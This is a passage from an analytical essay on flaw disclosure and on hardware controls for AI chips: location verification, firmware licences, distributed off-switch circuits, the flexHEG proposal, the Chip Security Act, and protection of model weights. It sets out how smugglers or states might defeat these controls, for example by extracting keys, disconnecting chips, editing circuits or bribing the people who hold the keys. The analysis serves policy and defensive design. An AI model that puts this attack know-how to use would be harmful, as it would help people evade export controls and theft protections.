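Volkswagen was more successful in England. By 2013 Garcia was at the University of Birmingham. He and Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, the cipher in many car immobilisers. An immobiliser stops a car from starting unless it recognises a chip in the key. The researchers had told the chip's maker of the weaknesses about nine months before they planned to publish, but Volkswagen found out only a few months before the planned date.

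In *Volkswagen v. Garcia*, the High Court temporarily prohibited publication of the full paper. The judge, Colin Birss, weighed the value of academic speech and the researchers' freedom to publish against the help he thought the details would give thieves. He also considered how the researchers had obtained the cipher, which they had extracted from a Bulgarian program for making car keys that had been on sale since 2009.

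Nobody could say for certain how the program's developers had learned the cipher. Birss thought the cipher had probably come from somebody's breach of confidence, and that the researchers should have realised this. He treated slicing open a chip as a legitimate way to discover a cipher, so the result might have been different if the researchers had done that themselves, as Garcia's team had largely done with MIFARE.

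The researchers refused to publish a shorter version without the cipher. After long negotiations, they published the paper in August 2015 with one sentence removed. The two-year delay probably helped Volkswagen somewhat, since few thieves can turn a commercial key-making program into a general attack on immobilisers. But most of the affected cars were still on the road with the same chips two years later, and the injunction couldn't remove the Bulgarian program from circulation.

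The two courts weighed the same interests differently. The Dutch judges thought the public needed to know that a product was faulty, while the English judge gave more weight to the people who already owned it.

### Coordinated disclosure

Researchers can often avoid these disputes through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker about a flaw privately and give it time to respond before they publish. The maker can prepare a repair, and the deadline makes the report harder to ignore. Ninety days is a common period for software.

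Chip makers often need longer notice before a researcher publishes a flaw. Even if a maker can't repair the chips it has sold, it can use the time to stop selling the faulty version, revoke keys and warn customers who rely on the control. But if the researcher never publishes, customers may go on buying a product that criminals already know how to break. Sometimes a reasonable compromise is to announce the flaw early but withhold the details needed to exploit it.

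Coordinated disclosure works less well when a control restricts the device's owner. Reporting a flaw in a bank's security module helps the bank that owns it, but reporting a flaw in a Nintendo console helps Nintendo take an ability away from console owners, some of whom would pay for the same information. An official reporting channel with generous rewards would help, but a government that wanted to unlock restricted AI chips could easily offer more.

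The risk of a lawsuit also discourages people from reporting flaws. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be A Crime* argues that good-faith researchers fear legal threats, largely because of the CFAA and the DMCA. In the 2024 rulemaking, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency also credited academics' statements that section 1201 of the DMCA had a "chilling effect" on their work.

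In August 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found a way to recover the HDCP master secret but wouldn't publish his results, because he travelled to the US regularly and feared prosecution under the DMCA. A month earlier, the FBI had arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov in the US over software that removed restrictions from e-books. A jury later acquitted Sklyarov's employer.

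Other researchers published essentially the same weakness in HDCP that year, so Ferguson's silence did little for its security, though his paper could have added some pressure to replace it. It is hard to say how often legal fears keep researchers from publishing, because nobody can count unwritten papers. Some of the evidence comes from people who were campaigning to change the law, but Ferguson's fear is easier to believe because he gave up a publication.

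The US Justice Department lowered the legal risk to researchers in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It may still be enough protection for a university with its own lawyers to disclose a flaw, but an amateur who can't afford a lawyer may reasonably choose to sell the flaw anonymously or keep it secret.

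### Export controls and China's reporting rules

Export law does little to restrict the spread of a design once somebody has published it. The US Export Administration Regulations can require a licence to send controlled technology abroad or to share it with a foreign national inside the US. But they generally don't cover unclassified technology that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Technology can meet this test if it appears in an article, a talk at an open conference or a page on the internet. Researchers can also send a paper to foreign reviewers if they intend to publish it.

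Some encryption software is subject to additional rules. Publishing a design also doesn't remove controls on the chips themselves. A company can therefore publish how its location verification works for engineers in Beijing to read, but it still needs a licence to ship them the processor. Its unpublished circuit layouts and manufacturing instructions may remain controlled too. It is less clear how the exemption applies to stolen documents posted online, though a licence requirement can't undo what foreign readers have already learned from them.

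A manufacturer that wants outside experts in several countries to examine a control can therefore publish the design instead of applying for an export licence for each expert.

China regulates the reporting of flaws more directly. Under rules that took effect in September 2021, companies that provide network products in China must report any vulnerability in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules encourage researchers to report vulnerabilities to the product's maker. They also limit when researchers can publish vulnerabilities, and prohibit them from giving unpublished ones to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker.

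In December 2021, Chinese media reported that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. An Alibaba engineer had reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, to the American foundation that maintained it, but the company had not promptly told the ministry. The suspension gave other Chinese companies a reason to inform the government too.

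*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including one linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The Chinese government can presumably use them to protect its own networks, but it may also learn about flaws before anyone has fixed them.

These rules could cause a problem for American controls on AI chips. Suppose a researcher tells an American manufacturer how to defeat the location verification on chips it sells in China. If the flaw counts as a vulnerability under the rules, the manufacturer might have to explain it to the Chinese government within two days. It's unclear whether a way around a restriction on the chip's owner would count, but a company with a large business in China might not want to risk breaking the rules by withholding it.

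### How far the law reaches

The law works best against people who sell things. Pirates need customers, payments and delivery, all of which leave records, and established companies have more to lose than anonymous hackers. HDCP's licensees kept using it after its master key leaked. Andrew Huang, who had broken the original Xbox, went to court before selling a device to record and edit HDCP video, arguing that section 1201 violated the First Amendment. A federal appeals court rejected his challenge in 2024.

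DirecTV used customer records from companies that sold card-programming equipment to find suspected pirates. By the mid-2000s it had sued more than 20,000 people, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which objected that some of them had bought the equipment for legitimate work. The lawsuits probably discouraged casual piracy, but DirecTV still had to replace its cards.

In 2020 police arrested Gary Bowser, a Canadian member of Team Xecuter, in the Dominican Republic. He pleaded guilty in the US to charges over the group's devices for the Nintendo Switch and other consoles, and a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. Prosecutors had also charged a French and a Chinese member of the group, but neither was in custody when the judge sentenced Bowser. The case disrupted a commercial supplier, but early Switches remained vulnerable, and their owners could already use free software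 instead of the group's devices.

SlySoft was harder to stop. AACS LA pursued the Antiguan company for years over its Blu-ray copying software. In 2014 a local court fined SlySoft's owner $30,000, but the company kept trading while he appealed. It closed in February 2016, almost nine years after it first bypassed an AACS LA revocation. Within weeks, former developers were offering its software under a new name, using a web address in Belize.

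None of these remedies would do much against a foreign government that wanted to unlock AI chips. It could obtain chips through intermediaries, unlock them in its own laboratory and share the method only with its own institutions. The manufacturer might never find out. Even if it did, a California court couldn't order a foreign ministry to hand over its equipment, as one had ordered Hotz to do.

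## Controls on AI chips

The hardest opponent for a control on AI chips would be a government that unlocks them in its own laboratory, but smugglers are more common at present. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, explains that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

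Location verification would let the American authorities find out where a chip is, but it wouldn't stop a chip in Shenzhen from working. An off-switch would stop the chip even if nobody knew where it was. People tend to confuse the two, partly because some proposals combine them by having a chip shut down when its location can't be verified.

### Timing a signed reply

To verify a chip's location, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond and nothing goes faster, so a chip that replies within *t* milliseconds is at most 150*t* km away.

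Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the landmark is in Singapore, roughly 300 km from the data centre and 2,600 km from Shenzhen.

| Reply time | Furthest the chip could be from Singapore | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 900 km | no |
| 15 ms | 2,250 km | no |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | yes |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | yes |

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply might be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Such a result is a reason to repeat the test or send an inspector, but it is not enough to accuse anyone of smuggling.

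Any other delay also makes the estimate worse. If the chip takes a millisecond to sign the nonce, the radius grows by 150 km. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an accuracy of about 20 miles at best from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one building from another. The authorities could get a smaller radius by assuming that signals travel through ordinary optical fibre, at about two-thirds of the speed of light, but then a smuggler with a faster radio link could make a chip seem closer than it is. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, treats spoofing equipment on a large scale as a theoretical concern for now.

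The system would be cheap to build. A small team of general software engineers made a prototype for Nvidia's H100 in a few weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports legislation on the subject. For running costs, Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for several dozen landmarks. IAPS estimated that 100 to 500 servers might be needed at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The difference is small compared with the value of a single shipment of 10,000 chips, which is $300 million at $30,000 a chip.

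### What a smuggler could do about it

Publishing the whole design would help smugglers very little. Even if they knew where every landmark was, they couldn't forge a chip's signature without its key. A relay attack wouldn't help them because the added delay would be detectable.

Location verification depends on keeping the private key inside each chip secret. Someone who extracted the key could use it to sign replies from a cheap computer in Malaysia while the chip itself ran in Shenzhen. TEE.fail describes forging attestations with an Intel key in much the same way. But the server expects a separate reply from every chip, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would need to extract 10,000 keys. Evading verification would therefore take a lot of work for each chip, provided the authorities compare the replies with a record of who bought which chip.

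This system has no authorising key, because the chips don't need permission to run, but Nvidia holds the key that certifies each chip's identity. The operator can repair most of the rest of the system by adding landmarks, changing the time limits or updating the software. It can't replace a key in a chip's fuses, so if one leaked, an inspector would have to check on that chip in person.

A smuggler's easiest option is to disconnect the chips. The server can't distinguish a chip in China that never responds from one that is in storage or has a faulty network connection. Suppose the authorities monitor 100,000 chips and 2% stop responding each month for innocent reasons. They would have 2,000 false alarms a month to investigate and could easily miss a smuggled batch of 200. How well the system works therefore depends heavily on whether anyone investigates the chips that don't respond.

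### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has confirmed that its Fleet Intelligence software can identify which country a chip is in. Before its release, TRT World described it as optional software that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025, mainly as a way for customers to monitor the condition of their chips. Infobae, an Argentine news site, noted that the company wouldn't say at the time whether the software would help against smuggling.

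On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the US, the "neoclouds" that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, and Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before a Senate committee to answer questions about how Nvidia's chips had reached China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Fleet Intelligence would help to detect and prevent smuggling but that no company could stop it alone.

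TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the tool as an open-source program that the customer installs on its servers, which reads data from the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the chips also provide signed evidence of their identity and configuration. The tool works with the older Hopper chips, which include the H100, but without that evidence. The owner of a Hopper server controls the computer that runs the program, so he could presumably change the program to report whatever he liked.

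Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will determine chips' locations during government audits. It also hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The 100,000 processors probably belong mostly to customers who had no reason to hide their chips' locations, since the tool was voluntary until now.

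Fleet Intelligence also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia without moving it, and the chip will still respond correctly to every query. The US Commerce Department addressed this separately in rules on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026.

### Licences checked by firmware

An off-switch has to be part of the chip, but adding one may not require a new chip. In 2024, James Petrie, a computing security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, proposed that makers add one to existing chip models through a firmware update. The firmware would let the chip work normally only if it had an unused licence signed by a regulator. The owner could carry the licence to the chip on a memory stick, so the chip would never have to go online. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie still considers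 this the fastest way to deploy a hardware-backed off-switch.

Ansari describes a similar scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip's performance falls to 1% of normal when its licence runs out. Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features in processors they already have, is a commercial precedent.

The chip has to refuse firmware that leaves out the licence check, including genuine versions from before the maker added it. It also has to remember which licences it has used, or the owner could use the same one forever. Both requirements rely on secure boot and fuses that many chips already have, so disclosing the design would reveal little apart from mistakes in the code.

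Two private keys would have to stay secret: the regulator's, which signs licences, and the manufacturer's, which signs firmware. Anyone who obtained either key could unlock every chip that accepts its signatures. People worry too little about the manufacturer's key, given that MSI failed to keep the equivalent key for its PCs secret. The manufacturer could also accidentally defeat the control by signing a test version without the check, as Nvidia did with Lite Hash Rate.

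Flaws in these controls should be easier to fix than flaws in a games console. PlayStation owners were able to refuse Sony's updates, but a regulator could withhold new licences from any chip whose attestation showed old firmware. The owner would then have to install the update or let the chip stop working. This works only until somebody finds a way to skip the licence check, because the owner then doesn't need another licence.

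Petrie admits that a determined attacker might physically attack a single point of failure, such as the firmware's licence check. That kind of attack defeated the Xbox One's boot ROM. An update would do little about chips already abroad, because their owners have no reason to install it.

### Ten thousand off-switches on one chip

Petrie's newer design would avoid a single point of failure by spreading up to 10,000 small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block would do a minor job that the chip needs, such as sending a packet of data left or right depending on the first bit of the packet's address.

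A block starts with a usage allowance of zero each time the chip powers on. It generates a random nonce and passes it, probably through the owner, to whoever authorises use of the chip. The authoriser signs the nonce, and this signature is the licence. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing operations and the chip's results become useless. A smuggler can't evade the control by keeping the chip offline, because the allowance runs out without new licences.

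The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block and needs roughly 9,000 gates. Petrie estimates that a whole block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The design follows Kerckhoffs's principle about as closely as an access control can. The factory builds the authoriser's public key into the circuits, and the main version of the block stores no secret. Someone who photographed every layer of the chip would learn how to check a licence but not how to sign one. Reusing old licences wouldn't help either, because the nonce has 128 bits. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks that needed two licences a day, the authoriser would sign about 36 trillion licences in five years, and the chance that a new nonce matched any of theirs would be about one in 10²⁵.

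However, anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could sign unlimited licences for every chip with the matching public key, and the maker couldn't change that public key because it is part of the silicon. If the authoriser lost every copy of the private key, all those chips would stop working permanently. The authoriser therefore needs backups, but each one could also be stolen. Petrie suggests keeping the key in tamper-resistant modules, requiring several independent parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips. He doesn't specify who the parties should be, but mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement.

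The authoriser would also have to program its signing system very carefully. The blocks check ECDSA signatures, and the authoriser would have to make 36 trillion of them without ever reusing a random number, a mistake Sony made with the PlayStation 3.

Thousands of blocks make an attack more expensive only if the attacker has to defeat each one separately, so they don't protect against a flaw that all the blocks share. For instance, if a change in voltage made every random number generator repeat its nonces, the chip's owner could reuse old licences. Petrie therefore wants each chip to contain several designs that depend on different assumptions. One uses a counter instead of random numbers, and another replaces public-key signatures with AES.

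One version uses no cryptography. The factory gives each block 10,000 random bits, and the authoriser keeps a copy. Each licence consists of the 50 bits the block requests. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would have seen at most half of the secret and would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in the next licence. Trying all 2²⁵ possibilities at one per second would take about a year.

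But this version stores secrets on the chip, which the main design avoids, and the authoriser has to keep a copy of them. If all 10,000 blocks on a chip worked this way, their secrets would take up 12.5 megabytes, and the authoriser's database for a million chips would take up 12.5 terabytes. Spies could copy that database without physical access to any chip, as GCHQ did with Gemalto's SIM keys.

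### What $1 billion would buy

Petrie mainly considers attacks by a secret project with $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise, but no state backing. He wants to stop it from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. If it unlocked exactly 10,000, it could spend $100,000 on each.

Most AI chips probably still sell for less than $100,000. Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, though newer models may well cost more. A project with $100,000 to spend per chip could instead buy two ordinary chips and have money left over, if it could find a seller.

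The chips also lose value while the project works on them. Petrie assumes that a chip stays in use for five years. A chip that rents for $3 an hour and never stands idle would earn about $131,000 in that time, before electricity. If the project spent the first two years learning how to unlock it, the remaining three would bring in only about $79,000. If unlocking cost $100,000 a chip, a commercial project would lose money even if the chips were free. A terrorist group or a rogue laboratory might not care about the loss.

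Whether $100,000 per chip would be enough depends on how the project attacks. Petrie expects the project would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them. For 5,001 blocks, $100,000 is about $20 a block. Ross Anderson put the price of using a focused ion beam at about $100 an hour, so $20 would pay for 12 minutes. At 12 minutes a block, one machine would need 1,000 hours for each chip. Two hundred machines working day and night would take almost six years to attack all 10,000 chips, which would be obsolete by then. Petrie also notes that the most common of these machines can't work precisely enough for the circuits on current AI chips, so these figures understate the difficulty of the attack.

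They also assume that every edit succeeds. If each edit had a 99.9% chance of success, a chip would have only about a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,001 edits, and the project would ruin roughly $6 million worth of chips, at $40,000 each, for every one it unlocked. With a 99.99% chance of success per edit, about 61% of the chips would survive.

A sensible criminal with $1 billion would look for a mistake that all the blocks share, or bribe the people who hold the authorising key, rather than edit the blocks. That budget could pay twenty officials $50 million each. Either approach would be a fixed cost in the earlier cost model, and unlocking each additional chip would then cost almost nothing. The arrangements for signing licences therefore probably matter more than whether a chip has 1,000 blocks or 10,000.

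### Ansari's doubts

Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few for one block. He points out that smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuits to hide their power consumption and detect faults, which Petrie's estimate doesn't include.

The objection is fair but not decisive. If the protections tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would still use only 1.5% of an H100. Hiding the power consumption is also less important than on a smartcard, because the main version of the block has no secret key for an attacker to recover, though it would matter for the versions that store one. The objection is stronger for fault detection, because designers would have to fit a detector into every block, and Raspberry Pi's experience with the RP2350 suggests that they can be wrong about how well their detectors work.

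Ansari also divides the likely attackers into three tiers. The lowest consists of companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. They would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence-checking software, and properly designed secure boot should stop many of them. The middle tier consists of well-funded groups without government backing. They could measure power consumption or interrupt a chip's voltage, though not on an industrial scale.

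Governments make up the top tier. They have laboratories that can edit or reconstruct a chip, but Ansari doubts that even they could afford to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He worries more that a government would get a back door into the design or the factory, which would affect an entire production run. Petrie's remedy is to inspect a sample of finished chips.

For this reason, Ansari thinks that controls on governments should be designed to be tamper-evident. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which can't prevent a country from misusing nuclear material but tries to make sure that others find out. This seems right for a treaty, where the other parties can respond to a violation. It is less satisfactory for a stolen shipment, because the chips stay unlocked even if the tampering is discovered.

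None of the purpose-built controls exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that replacing enough old chips with the new ones would take another four years. If work started now, a treaty couldn't rely on them before 2032.

### A guarded processor beside the chip

The third approach is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, the tamper-protected device that Petrie and Onni Aarne want to make open source. It would put a second chip, the guarantee processor, in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. Everything going in or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could therefore count the AI chip's calculations, stop it when a licence expired, and sign records of what it had done.

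This kind of control could enforce much more detailed rules than an off-switch. For example, it could provide evidence that a developer had stayed under an agreed limit on training, or had not done some particular thing. An off-switch shows only that somebody approved the chip's use.

The design could be public, but the guarantee processor's private key must stay secret, since anyone who had it could sign false records. The enclosure must therefore erase the key if someone opens it, and in some versions it would also blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. IBM's 4758 could erase its keys when someone tampered with it, but engineers sealing an AI chip would also have to remove hundreds of watts of heat without leaving a way in. False alarms would be expensive if each one destroyed a $40,000 processor.

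As with firmware licensing, anyone who could sign updates for the guarantee processor could change its rules. This makes flexHEG the easiest of the purpose-built designs to repair, but it also gives attackers another key to steal. Under the proposal, operating licences could require approval from all or most of a group of governments.

Ansari points out that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, unlike Petrie's scattered blocks, although one enclosure is easier to harden than 10,000 separate circuits. Nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow down the AI chip. According to the proposal itself, early versions might have to compromise on security, and a high standard of physical protection could take several years to achieve.

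Ansari cites work by Lennart Heim, who has written widely on controlling AI through computing power. Heim and his co-authors concluded that detailed verification of a customer's work was "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". flexHEG is meant to solve this by letting the processor see the data and disclose only the result, but then the customer has to trust the processor.

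### Buyers who suspect a back door

In the summer of 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its chips. American politicians had recently proposed tracking exported chips, and the regulator wanted to know whether such features could give the US access to Chinese systems. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors or "kill switches" and argued that both were bad ideas.

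Timing a signed reply requires neither of them, as Transformer pointed out. But a Chinese buyer had no good way to check Nvidia's denial, because Nvidia doesn't publish its chip designs. The buyer could watch what a chip sent over the network and still miss a function that only a secret command would activate.

An open design would let the buyer's engineers look for hidden functions, but they would still need evidence that the factory had built the design they reviewed. Fleet Intelligence's open-source program allows some of this inspection, although the buyer still has to trust the underlying chip and the service that receives the data.

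Even a harmless licensing feature can look like a data leak. The nonces from Petrie's blocks are supposed to be random, and well-encrypted data also looks random, so an operator couldn't tell from the numbers alone whether a chip was requesting licences or leaking a few kilobytes of secret data each day. Petrie acknowledges that this could concern operators who deliberately keep their data centres off the internet. They would have less reason to worry if they could inspect the random number generator.

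Disclosing a control's design helps less if the buyer objects to the control itself. Publishing the design of an off-switch proves to a foreign government that Washington can turn off its data centres. Ansari considers this objection the main obstacle to remote disabling, ahead of the engineering, and notes that the IAEA has no power to shut down any country's reactors. The objection might disappear if the foreign government held part of the key that authorises a shutdown.

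If the US and China shared the key and both had to sign every licence, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. If either signature were enough, each could authorise its own chips, so the off-switch would restrain neither. If more governments shared the key, a majority could decide, but each government would have to trust that it wouldn't end up in the minority. A treaty could limit the reasons for refusing a licence, but the signature scheme can't check whether a refusal was justified.

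Heim's other main caution is political. With Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield, he warned that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties, and that centralising control could entrench existing inequalities of power. A government that can refuse licences to smugglers could also refuse them to critics. This risk is much greater for off-switches than for location checks, although an oppressive government could also use a register of who owns which chips.

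American companies also worry that foreign customers might see tracked chips as American surveillance equipment and buy from Huawei instead. Transformer reported in 2025 that Chinese competitors were still far behind in quality and quantity, so most customers could not have switched without a large sacrifice.

### What the Chip Security Act asks for

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a bipartisan version in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

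The Chip Security Act would require data-centre AI chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" to show whether someone had diverted them to a prohibited country. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities, so the mechanism could be something other than a circuit. The office expected the Commerce Department to need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

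In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a later text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the annual defence bill. It gives Commerce a year to issue a final rule and specifies the location option as a timed query from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware. Commerce could require different mechanisms for different countries and companies, or waive the requirements if they put American chips at too great a disadvantage.

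The June text is fairly weak on tampering. Under it, the rule "may" require companies to tell Commerce when a mechanism can't confirm a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence that somebody has disabled or spoofed it. The original 2025 bill made such reports compulsory, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Neither reporting duty would restrain the person doing the tampering. The June text contains no separate ban on unlocking a chip, so unless Commerce's rules covered the point, it would leave open whether an owner who did so had broken American law.

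Within two years of the bill's passage, and annually for three years after that, the Commerce Department would have to assess ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat them "at-scale", which is the right thing to measure. Commerce could then require stronger mechanisms, but would have up to two years after each assessment to do so. Protection against tampering might therefore not become compulsory until four years after the law passed, when many of the chips on sale today will be close to retirement.

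The June text also says it doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area, or any location check that needs a hardware change. So it would not lead to Petrie's security blocks or flexHEG, although it leaves Commerce's other export control powers unchanged. It would not lead to firmware licensing either, because that stops the chip from working.

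In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, points out a weakness in the audit option. The March version of the Act calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow chips to replace missing ones, or move things he doesn't want them to see. Signed identities would expose borrowed chips, but only if the inspectors checked the signatures as well as the labels.

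### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. In an earlier letter, trade groups had asked for a full technical review before Congress passed anything. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety legislation, complained that the industry wanted proof that the technology worked worldwide while opposing the deployment that could provide it.

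Most of the evidence now suggests that location checks are possible, contrary to the industry's position. Engineers had built the H100 prototype by 2025, and CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could comply. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked about it. But in November the company announced that it would require the neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, which suggests that it thinks location checks are possible.

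The industry may have been right in a narrower sense, because a prototype's success in locating a cooperative owner's chip is weak evidence that it could locate one whose owner has spent months trying to fool it. Nobody has tested location verification against smugglers on a large scale. Still, CSET concluded in September 2026 that timed queries were the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae. MIT Technology Review considered them the hardest to evade. The alternatives also rely on honest people and good records, so timed queries don't have to be perfect to be an improvement.

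By early December the bill was close to becoming law. Maggie Eastland, a journalist covering the negotiations, reported that Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Her unnamed sources said that the bill had changed very little, but the negotiators hadn't yet released the final text. Congress still had to pass the package, which looked likely because Congress had passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

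Before the Chip Security Act existed, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Act covers only tracking. He plans to introduce another bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

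## Protecting model weights

A licence requirement like Foster's would control who can run an AI chip. Developers also want chips to keep the weights of the models running on them secret, which is harder. If smugglers unlock 50 chips, an off-switch still works on all the others. But someone who copies a model's weights can run them on any suitable hardware, without the developer's monitoring, and pass on any number of copies that nobody can recall.

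*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so someone who steals the weights avoids nearly all the expense.

RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, so the leaker did not have to bypass any protections on a chip.

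### One loss is enough

Giving every chip its own key limits the damage a breach can do to a fleet of chips, but it protects a model's weights much less. Every site that runs the model needs the weights, so a single breach can reveal the full set, even if each copy has its own key.

Suppose *n* sites hold the weights, and each has an independent chance *p* of a breach in a given year. The chance that no site is breached is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table sets *p* at 1% and compares the weights with an off-switch, assuming that each site has 1,000 chips and that a breach unlocks all of them.

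| Sites | Chips in total | Average number unlocked in a year | Chance of losing the weights in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 63% |

With 100 sites, the off-switch still controls 99% of the chips on average, but the weights have probably been stolen. To reduce the chance of theft to 5% a year, the developer would have to cut *p* to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, at every site.

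Real sites aren't equally secure. If nine sites each have a 1% chance of a breach and a poorly secured tenth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one breach is about 27%, and making the other nine perfect would only reduce it to 20%. Breaches also aren't fully independent. If the only danger were a flaw in software that all the sites shared, they would tend to be breached together, and the chance of at least one breach would be closer to that of a single site. This helps little, because the attacker could use the flaw at whichever site was easiest to reach.

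The cheapest way to protect model weights is to keep fewer copies of them. RAND recommends confining copies to a small number of monitored systems, and lists forgotten, less secure copies among the ways thieves could obtain the weights. Not all developers have done this. In a talk, *Security*, a contributor to a security standard for AI companies said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become rarer.

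### Releasing weights to a chip

Confidential inference means running a trained model inside a TEE, so that the machine's operator can't read the weights, the users' data, or both. These are separate goals. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, promises in the *Security Model* for one of its products to hide customers' prompts and responses. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the technique as a way to protect the company's weights as well as users' data.

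Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) and Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describe much the same procedure for weights:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary storage. A separate key service holds the key.
2. The server starts a protected virtual machine, which fetches the encrypted file and creates a new pair of keys of its own.
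3. The virtual machine sends the key service an attestation of the hardware and software, which includes its new public key.
4. A verifier compares the attestation with a list of approved configurations. It may ask Intel or Nvidia to check the parts that concern their chips.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it over. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU.

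The program in the virtual machine contains no secrets, so the developer can publish it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to read the source code and confirm that the running version matches it, because a program that can decrypt the weights could also leak them.

The chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, because methods for computing on encrypted data are much too slow for large models.

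| Stage | Are the weights in plaintext? | What protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | usually | the developer's staff controls and network |
| Storage and delivery | no | encryption and the key service |
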